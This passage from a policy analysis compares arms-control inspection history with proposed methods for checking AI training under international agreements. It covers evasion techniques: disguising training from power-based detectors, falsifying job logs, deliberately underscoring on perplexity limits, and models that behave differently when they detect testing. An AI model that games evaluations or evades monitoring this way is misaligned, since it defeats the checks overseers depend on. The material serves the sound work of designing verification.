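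Yet in almost 30 years no government has asked for a challenge inspection. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never demanded an inspection. A government that asks for one may have to reveal what its spies know, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

The procedure would also be too slow for AI. A host can keep challenge inspectors outside the fence for up to 108 hours after they land, but the 100,000-chip data centre described earlier could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling in under three hours. While they wait, inspectors can check lorries for barrels of nerve agent, but they cannot check whether someone has sent a file out by cable.

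### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avert American airstrikes, weeks after rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared weapons at 26 locations and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships took away for destruction. The OPCW (2026) has verified that all 27 production facilities Syria declared have been destroyed.

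The attacks continued. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes how a government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma in April 2018, killing about 43 people. The gas was chlorine, a common industrial chemical. As the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium points out, a government can wage chemical war with industrial chemicals even after inspectors have supervised the destruction of its sarin. But Syrian forces also used sarin in 2017, when they should have had none left.

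From 2014, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could not confirm that Syria had declared all its chemical weapons, and for years they suspected it had not. Their chemists found that sarin from one of the 2017 attacks matched samples from Syria's declared stockpile. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian government forces were responsible for several chemical attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time OPCW staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, while Russia protected it in the Security Council.

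The weapons turned up only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* reports that in May 2026 inspectors working with the new government recovered more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin, from undeclared sites. The rockets were the type used at Ghouta, and Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that some of the bombs matched those from the 2017 attacks. By May 2026 the new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

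Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reported in July that members had lifted the suspension. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The OPCW has reason to suspect about 100 more sites, Newsday reports, so much of the search remains. Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today that he doubts a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

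So inspection in Syria was a partial failure. It eliminated a large stockpile that Assad could otherwise have used. It also raised well-founded suspicions fairly quickly, but these were confirmed only after a change of government. Trapp, who spent 13 years on the OPCW's staff, thinks the system worked well until the Syrian attacks and the 2018 nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, when members divided along political lines.

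### Missiles under mutual inspection

The INF Treaty subjected its two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, to some of the most intrusive verification they had ever accepted. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019).

Each side first counted the other's missiles at listed sites. It could then make up to 185 short-notice visits over 13 years: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five. Throughout those 13 years, about 30 American inspectors lived next to a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk and watched what left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

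These rights ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, now known as the 9M729. The American withdrawal statement, reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), dates the programme to the mid-2000s or earlier.

The treaty allowed a country to fly a missile further than 500 km from a fixed launcher if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. It also allowed flights shorter than 500 km from a mobile launcher. American intelligence concluded that Russia had developed a banned weapon by testing the same missile in both ways, so that each flight looked legal. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own, including that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

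Russia may have cheated because the inspectors had gone home, but they could easily have missed a new cruise missile even when they were there. They had been allowed to visit only listed sites, and the factory at Votkinsk made ballistic missiles. An AI treaty would need to guard against the same trick by developers, who could combine training runs that are each small enough to be legal. The MIRI draft partly covers this with its separate limit on retraining older models.

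New START, which took effect in 2011, let Russia and the United States each deploy up to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads. They exchanged data twice a year, and each could make 18 inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* Satellite images show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carries, so on up to ten of those inspections, inspectors could choose a missile for the hosts to open. The warheads were covered so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. If a country had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random checks would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles, and twenty checks over two years would have had about an 88% chance.

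Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, demanding that the United States end its support for Ukraine, and both countries stopped exchanging data. American officials then had to judge Russia's compliance mostly from their own intelligence. This period is therefore the closest thing to an experiment on what inspectors had contributed. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the State Department could still rule out any large-scale activity above the limits, but for 2024 it could say only that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number.

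The missing inspections did limited harm in the short run, because a few extra warheads hardly matter when each side has 1,550. An AI agreement would have less room for error, because one hidden training run might be enough to win the AI race.

New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the US and Russian nuclear arsenals without a binding limit for the first time since 1972. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied, and on the day the treaty expired he called for a new and better one. Nobody was negotiating a new treaty that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

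### A test-ban network that works without a treaty

The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and the United States, China and North Korea are among those that have not. A preparatory organisation in Vienna has nevertheless built most of a planned network of 337 facilities. The network monitors for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and samples the atmosphere for radioactive material.

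North Korea never signed the treaty, but the network detected all six of its nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first was the hardest to detect, because the network was incomplete and the explosion was under one kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Even so, more than 20 seismic stations recorded the tremor. Two weeks later, a station in Yellowknife, in northern Canada, picked up traces of radioactive xenon, evidence that the explosion had been nuclear.

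None of this stopped North Korea from testing. The network also can't settle disputes about extremely small explosions. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably conducting such tests, which Russia denied. On-site inspectors might be able to tell, but members can request an inspection only once the treaty is in force.

Seismic sensors can detect a sizeable nuclear test from other countries because the explosion shakes the ground there. The testing country doesn't have to admit inspectors, and a seismometer in Canada reveals nothing about how the bomb works. The network was also easy to build early because no nuclear power had to expose a weapons site to it. An AI training run produces no comparable signal.

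### The Alva Myrdal Centre's comparison

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares arrangements like these statistically. Its data come from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden and cover 99 ways of checking compliance, taken from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015.

In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time and use inspectors from an international institution 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members use institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras, seals and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Two-party treaties contain all ten of the database's promises not to interfere with national technical means, which are a state's own ways, such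 as satellites, of watching another state without its help.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need a new agency. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because they think governments don't request one when the suspect has a powerful protector, as Syria had in Russia. Automatic triggers are a sensible answer to the chemical treaty's unused search power, but they would probably cause more false alarms, which could make an agreement impossible in the earlier example of two rivals. A great power could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

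The figures show what the treaties provide for, not whether those provisions detected any cheating. The remote-monitoring result may partly reflect what was being inspected, since nuclear plants stay in one place for decades and missiles move. The numbers are also small. The published percentages would fit 18 of 38 mechanisms in the larger treaties and three of 61 in the two-party ones. If so, one more case among the 61 would cut the ratio between the two percentages from about ten to about seven.

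They also warn that AI is a harder subject because chips, unlike sarin, have civilian uses. But chlorine has civilian uses too, and the chlorine attacks in Syria show that chemical inspectors already face this problem. The chemical treaty clearly bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, but an inspector still has to work out what a particular tank of chlorine is for.

### What separated success from failure

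Missiles and shells are easy to count, and the treaties that covered them led to the most verified destruction of weapons. Counting helps inspectors confirm what a government shows them, but it did much less to prevent cheating. Syria hid rockets that were just as easy to count as the ones it declared. Biological weapons are very hard to count, since anyone with a few living cells can grow a stockpile. AI resembles both kinds of weapon, because its chips can be counted but its model weights are easily copied.

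A treaty with few parties is easier to agree and easier to end. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and remained in force after one of them gassed its own people, whereas the INF Treaty ended when the United States withdrew. A treaty between two states also does not bind other states. Trump gave China's missiles as a second reason for leaving the INF Treaty, and Russian officials had complained for years that their neighbours could build missiles that Russia could not. An AI agreement between the United States and China could draw the same complaint about whichever country ranked third in AI.

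Equal treatment seems to help if it means the parties end up in the same position. The Soviet Union accepted a treaty that required it to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, because both would end up with none. But the biological treaty also treats its members equally, and this did not restrain the Soviet Union.

Political relations probably mattered most. The Soviet Union let inspectors into missile bases after Gorbachev changed its foreign policy, Putin kept them out during the war in Ukraine, and Syria opened its secret sites after a revolution. Inspectors' techniques had very little to do with these changes. Russia now refuses to discuss arms control separately from the rest of its relationship with the United States, and China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI inspectorate should therefore expect to lose access in a crisis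 and gather as much as it can from sensors and suppliers outside the host country's control.

These treaties are too few to separate these causes with any confidence, especially since countries on good terms also find it easier to agree on equal limits and thorough inspections.

### Whether inspection only works on the willing

Sceptics object that governments accept inspection only where they would have complied anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a version of this argument in 1996, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They suggested that governments mostly keep their treaties because the treaties require little more than governments would have done without them.

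This can make a treaty look far more effective than it is. Imagine 100 countries, of which 90 have no interest in a weapon and ten want it. The 90 and two of the ten join a treaty banning it, and inspections deter one of those two. Then 99% of members comply and all eight countries outside the treaty build the weapon, even though inspections changed the behaviour of only one government.

Researchers have tried to correct for this, with mixed results. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein found that much of the apparent effect of an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments came from differences between the countries that signed up and those that did not. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year, using another method, that the effect survived. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu allowed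 for countries' reasons for joining and still found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their result is the most relevant, but it concerns membership as a whole, so it can't show how much of the effect came from inspectors.

The historical cases rule out the strongest form of the objection. Syria accepted inspectors while intending to cheat, as Iraq and North Korea had done under the nuclear treaty, yet it still gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that it would presumably have kept otherwise. But the threat of airstrikes made Assad sign, and inspectors could then confirm how much he had surrendered.

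"Would have complied anyway" is also ambiguous, because a government may be willing to comply only if it trusts others to do the same. In this situation, known as a stag hunt, inspection can supply the missing trust. The Soviet Union might have scrapped some of its 1,846 missiles on its own to save money, but it is hard to imagine it scrapping all of them without watching the Americans destroy theirs.

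The objection is much stronger against an AI treaty that starts with countries that have no frontier developers. Fifty such countries could sign and comply perfectly for years without slowing any frontier project.

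## Whether AI development can be checked from outside

Inspectors at a frontier developer would have to find its chips, learn what the chips are computing, and identify the resulting models. Each step brings them closer to the company's secrets, so the later checks face the same conflict between transparency and security that makes arms control rare.

### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and many small linked sites can do the work of one large data centre. Inspectors would compare suppliers' sales records with what each country declares. If the declarations fell short of the sales, inspectors would know that chips were missing but not where they had gone.

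Satellite images and electricity records can help outsiders detect the largest sites. An H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them use about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. A site that size needs a substation and rows of cooling units, which are visible in satellite images. A site with 10,000 chips uses about as much power as a large factory, and satellite images don't show what is inside the building. Baker and colleagues treat these images as a supplement to stronger checks.

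A chip could also help to prove where it is. Servers in known places send it a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 km of the server. The inspector learns the chip's rough location but nothing about what it is computing. However, the chip has to identify itself with a secret key, and MIRI's *Summary* of the paper warns that current chips don't protect their keys against a well-equipped attacker.

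Site visits need no new technology. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre, look for tampering, and leave cameras to check that no chips are removed. They would learn the number and type of chips a company has, which is much less sensitive than its code. Scher and Thiergart think that visits could begin as soon as governments allowed them, and that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready.

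Governments would also have to decide which chips an agreement would cover. Harack and colleagues point out that the best graphics cards for gamers are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Exempting gaming cards would make the agreement far easier to run, but would leave some AI work outside it from the start.

### Checking what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. Measuring their electricity use is one way to tell which they are doing without seeing any code or data.

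During training, thousands of chips work on a step together, exchange results, and start the next step. The cycle takes about a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with it. Answering customers' questions produces no steady rhythm because the questions arrive irregularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that uses a technique from sonar to follow the training rhythm even when it drifts. The detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and needed only two meter readings a second.

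The researchers also tried eight ways of disguising training. The most successful hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, that disguise also required 93–267% more computation to get the same result. If this held for large models, a 290-day run would take 560 to 1,060 days. But all the power data came from a mathematical model of a data centre, and other work with a similar pattern of power use can set off the detector.

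Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a closer form of monitoring, using a sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip to record its current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson fitted a detector only to permitted work, such as generating text or sitting idle, so that anything unfamiliar would raise an alarm and inspectors wouldn't have to predict how somebody might cheat. On the test day, the detector caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

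If those 188 bursts are a fair sample, the true detection rate for this kind of concealment is probably above 98%. However, the model on the chip was far smaller than frontier models, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector. Kimpson reports that other detectors, tested in two 2026 studies, reached 97% and 98% accuracy in ordinary conditions, but that detection fell as low as 43% against one unfamiliar disguise.

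Kimpson's method also depends on an honest and complete recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the alarm sounded almost constantly while the chip was idle, so inspectors would at least know something was wrong. If the operator corrupts the recording, the detector can miss training without any such warning. Inspectors would therefore need to control the recording and regularly test the alarm with training they had started themselves, although this would not expose every fault.

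False alarms could be a bigger practical problem. The detector raised one during 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 100,000 chips raised alarms that often, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour. They could probably ignore alarms from a few isolated chips, since a large training run uses thousands of chips together, but an experiment on one chip can't show how well that would work.

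Network taps give inspectors more detail. A tap copies the data passing through a cable, whether between machines or between the data centre and the outside world. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add taps to an existing site. A tap that passed everything to a foreign inspector would reveal the model, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures a cluster's traffic for later checking in a way both sides can trust. A digital fingerprint is a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can work out the file from the string.

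Inspectors could then re-run a sample of the work. The operator keeps a log of every job, along with the code and data. When inspectors pick a job, the operator loads it into a small data centre that both sides built and guard together. The computers there compare the fingerprints, repeat the job, and report only whether the result matches. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because two runs of the same job may round numbers differently.

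The log also has to account for nearly all of the chips' time. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is more realistic for a long run than the 10¹⁵ assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so the run would use about 8% of them. If the operator can account for 95%, the remaining 5% is too little for a run of that size. With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, the operator would have to account for more than 99%.

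To hide the larger run, the operator would have to falsify about 8% of the log. Inspectors who re-ran 37 equal slices of the log, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false slice. Under the lower limit, they would need to re-run about 380. These figures assume that re-running a false slice always exposes it, but Baker and colleagues still list better tests for fake code and data among the unsolved problems.

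Another option is to make large-scale training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. If a model has a trillion parameters and training sends two bytes for each of them at every step, one exchange over a one-gigabit-per-second link would take more than four hours. The same link could carry about 20,000 pages of text every second, so customers would hardly notice the limit. Inspectors would have to examine the cables but not the code. Better ways of splitting up training would weaken this check, so the permitted speed might have to fall over time.

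Governments could also restrict some sites to chips that can't train models. Companies already sell chips specialised for running finished models, but according to MIRI's summary, a determined state might still be able to train on them. Engineers would have to design new chips specifically to prevent training.

### Checking which model is in use

A government may care more about what a model can do than about how a company trained it. Inspectors would then need to confirm that the company is using the model they tested. They could take a fingerprint of the weights during the test and compare it with the fingerprint of the model running in the data centre. If the company had swapped in another model or retrained the one that passed, the fingerprints would not match.

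The test could take place inside a trusted execution environment, a locked-off part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved. The developer can't see the inspectors' questions, the inspectors can't copy the model's weights, and both receive the score. Some leading AI chips already have this feature, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a powerful government.

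The developer might also worry that the inspectors' secret test is really meant to extract information about the model. Harack and colleagues suggest checking the test itself, so that the developer can confirm what it does without learning the questions in advance.

Even so, the test may be a poor one. A model may perform badly because the testers haven't found the right way to use it, and some models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects future models to have more of this awareness (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Inspectors may therefore be able to prove that a company is using the model they approved before anyone knows how to judge whether it should have been approved.

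### What employees could report

People inside a project can reveal things that no sensor records, such as a secret site or the purpose of a training run. Inspectors could interview staff separately and look for contradictions. A whistleblower programme would protect employees who report violations from punishment. Baker and colleagues want such programmes to be narrow and confidential, so that staff can report a violation without making trade secrets public.

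The value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Suppose that each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is about 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 do. Large secret projects are therefore riskier for a cheat than small ones, but AI is already doing more of the work that used to require staff. In a country that punishes whistleblowers' families, the 1% figure may be far too high.

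As AI takes over research, developers could train it to refuse work that breaks an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. This approach also requires a way to check that the operator is using the AI trained this way and hasn't removed the training.

### From designs to working equipment

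Baker and colleagues sort the main verification methods into six layers. Each layer, if complete, is supposed to be enough to verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Give the most detailed view of a chip's work | Governments may not trust the suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
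| Power meters and other sensors, combined with re-running | Can work with existing chips | Need trusted computers for the re-runs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Need little preparation | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Need little preparation | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | May not need the other side's permission | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

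Several layers of verification help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 30% of violations independently, fewer than 3% of violations get past all three. If one weakness, such as a corrupt supplier, defeats all three, the extra layers add very little.

Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But they expect people to be able to get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise judge that most of the methods they studied need years of research before anyone can use them. One of the quicker designs is a secure processor that sits beside an existing AI chip and checks its work. They think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years.

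Harack and colleagues are more hopeful in their July 2025 report, despite making pessimistic assumptions: developers can split training between distant sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work too. They expect that five years of serious effort would make it possible to verify compliance with rules for computing in data centres, which nobody could do robustly in 2025. Engineers might need only a few months to build and install some devices outside the chips, partly because such devices don't require the most advanced manufacturing and the two sides could make them together. New features inside chips would take several years to spread.

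The estimates of months and years are compatible, because a device can exist long before anyone has shown that it can resist a hostile government. Two companies are now trying to show that theirs can. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot system for re-running AI work, which combines network taps with software for checking a model's outputs on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo also hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team decides how to test the equipment, tries to defeat it, and publishes both the failures and the successes.

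Lucid's arrangement is promising because the team attacking the equipment also controls the test plan, so the company can't quietly choose an easy test. Amodo says developers of these tools still need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, since some tools can check only one claim.

### How a fixed compute threshold erodes

Even perfect monitoring of a compute threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, and with the same 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the requirements for a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall as follows:

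| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Time on 100,000 chips | 29 days | 5 days | 19 hours |
| Time on 10,000 chips | 290 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| Chips needed to finish in 290 days | 10,000 | 1,700 | 280 |

Two years from now, a developer could therefore train an equally capable model while staying far below a limit of 10²⁶. The 280 chips needed would cost around $9 million at the H100 price used earlier and use about as much electricity as a large supermarket. If efficiency grew only threefold a year, 10,000 chips could still train the model in 32 days by then.

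An inspectorate could lower the threshold each year, but then it would have to monitor smaller sites and account for more of their chips' time. A fixed threshold would still slow the leading developers, because they could no longer combine better algorithms with ever larger training runs.

A regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would already miss some models that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year used under 10²⁶ operations") reports further comments by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. Anthropic described 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, a California law on frontier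 AI, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵.

With sixfold progress a year, cutting the threshold tenfold makes up for only about 15 months. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, so the cut would roughly restore the threshold's original reach, which would then start to shrink again.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Some of these agreements assume that developers can safely publish better algorithms because inspectors will be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. The user Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most", so its largest models may well have exceeded 10²⁶. If so, a higher threshold would still be of some use for the newest models, but the ones just behind them would already be below it.

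### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes measuring the model instead of the computation. After pre-training, a language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Call the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that really came next *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. Then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*, and perplexity = e^loss.

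A perplexity of 2 means that the model predicts as well as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI measures it on some of its own computer code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems at around 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

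Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross the first limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

That decision may be urgent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older pace and less than five months at the newer one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of test code was small and that OpenAI's way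 of measuring loss could explain some of the change, though he doubts that it does.

A limit based on perplexity would reflect improvements in algorithms that a compute threshold misses. If a better algorithm produces a stronger base model from the same computation, the loss falls and the model moves closer to the limit. But companies can't compare their scores directly, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. One company splits the passage into 250 tokens and reports a loss of 0.80 per token. The other splits it into 320 and reports 0.63. Davidmanheim warns that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the difference, provided that everyone used the same text.

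Kaplan replied to Pachocki on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He calls loss an "excellent research tool" but thinks a limit on it would be easy to game and would miss much of what makes models capable. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model for good results. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Anthropic uses. Mowshowitz similarly finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Kaplan fears that companies facing a limit on pre-training would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

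In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think existing base models may already be good enough for a company to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. That system could then design smarter successors despite a limit on pre-training perplexity. Companies would also keep discovering better algorithms that they weren't allowed to use, and progress could jump if someone stole the algorithms or the limit ended. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support the proposal if a reasonable third party runs it, because slowing one source of progress would gain some time and the rules could improve later.

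Checking perplexity would require deeper access than counting chips. Inspectors would need the base model from before reinforcement learning, which customers normally never see, and a secret text to test it on. A company near the limit would also want its model to score badly, which reverses the usual incentive in testing. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. A week after Pachocki's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which does not say who would do this auditing, according to The Rupture Brief. Kaplan suggests basing evaluators inside the companies.

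Compute is probably most useful for deciding which projects to inspect. A low compute threshold could trigger an inspection without banning anything. Inspectors could then measure the model's perplexity, test it after reinforcement learning, and ask how much AI had sped up the company's research. McCandlish also wants rules to consider a model's actual abilities and the pace of research alongside computation. These checks would cover more of what matters than compute alone, but they would expose more of the company's work.

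### What inspectors could check today

| Claim | Method | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A declared data centre contains the chips on its list | Site visits, cameras and sales records | Possible now, with access |
| A country has no large secret data centre | Supply-chain records, satellites, intelligence and whistleblowers | Partly possible now, but much weaker for smaller sites |
| A site is running finished models and not training new ones | Power monitoring and slow connections between groups of chips | Promising in simulations and on single chips, but not yet proven at a full-size site |
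| A company trained a model with the code and data it declared | Network taps and re-running | Pilot stage, probably years from resisting a hostile state |
| A company is using the model that passed a test | Fingerprints and trusted execution environments | Basic versions are close, but existing chips may not be secure enough |
| A model is below a dangerous level of ability | Evaluations, perhaps including perplexity | Still an unsolved scientific problem |

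Governments that wanted an agreement now could verify a freeze on moving chips, or a complete shutdown of certain sites, much more easily than a limit on what working sites do. Inspectors can see whether a building has power, but they can't yet be sure what a busy data centre is computing unless its owner gives them far more access than any government has offered.

A full-scale version of the trial suggested earlier, in which one team hides training runs and inspectors look for them, would settle much of the disagreement about the middle rows of the table. It would have to run for several months in a data centre with thousands of chips doing their ordinary work. Inspectors would have to catch the hidden runs before those runs finished, without raising more alarms than they could investigate. A second team should try to extract the company's secrets from the monitoring data, because a system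 that catches every violation but leaks the model would be useless to rivals. American and Chinese engineers would both have to choose the attackers, or one side could dismiss a good result by saying that its rival had made the test too easy.

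## Whether competing firms can hold to a shared limit

Even with working monitoring equipment, an agreement would require several companies to build AI more slowly than they could. Some of their leaders say they want to slow down, but they compete for the same customers, staff and investors, and each wants the limit to bind the others too.

### What a company loses by slowing alone

A customer can often switch to another company's model by changing a few lines of code, so a company that falls behind may lose business within weeks. Its researchers may also leave for a laboratory with newer models. Investors have paid for fast growth too. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding.

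Competition can reward caution as well. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. A company can also lose staff by racing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. Basu reports that in the same month Altman put off OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". It is hard to tell from these cases whether the pressure to race or the pressure to be cautious is stronger, but the people under both have mostly asked someone else to set the pace.

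### The letter of July 2026

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published on July 28, is the best-known request of this kind. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the first signers. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The number of signers had risen to 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the first day's list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows that 267 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

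The signers asked the US government to back an international project to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to pause or slow down yet, and they did not specify a speed limit or a body to enforce one.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied, "It is their company. They could just stop." His objection is only partly fair, because a company that stops can't make its competitors do the same. Other critics suspected the leading companies of wanting rules that would keep newcomers out. The Next Web also notes that on the day Zhao signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories talked too much about doom. A chief scientist's signature therefore doesn't commit the company.

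### Promises that depend on rivals

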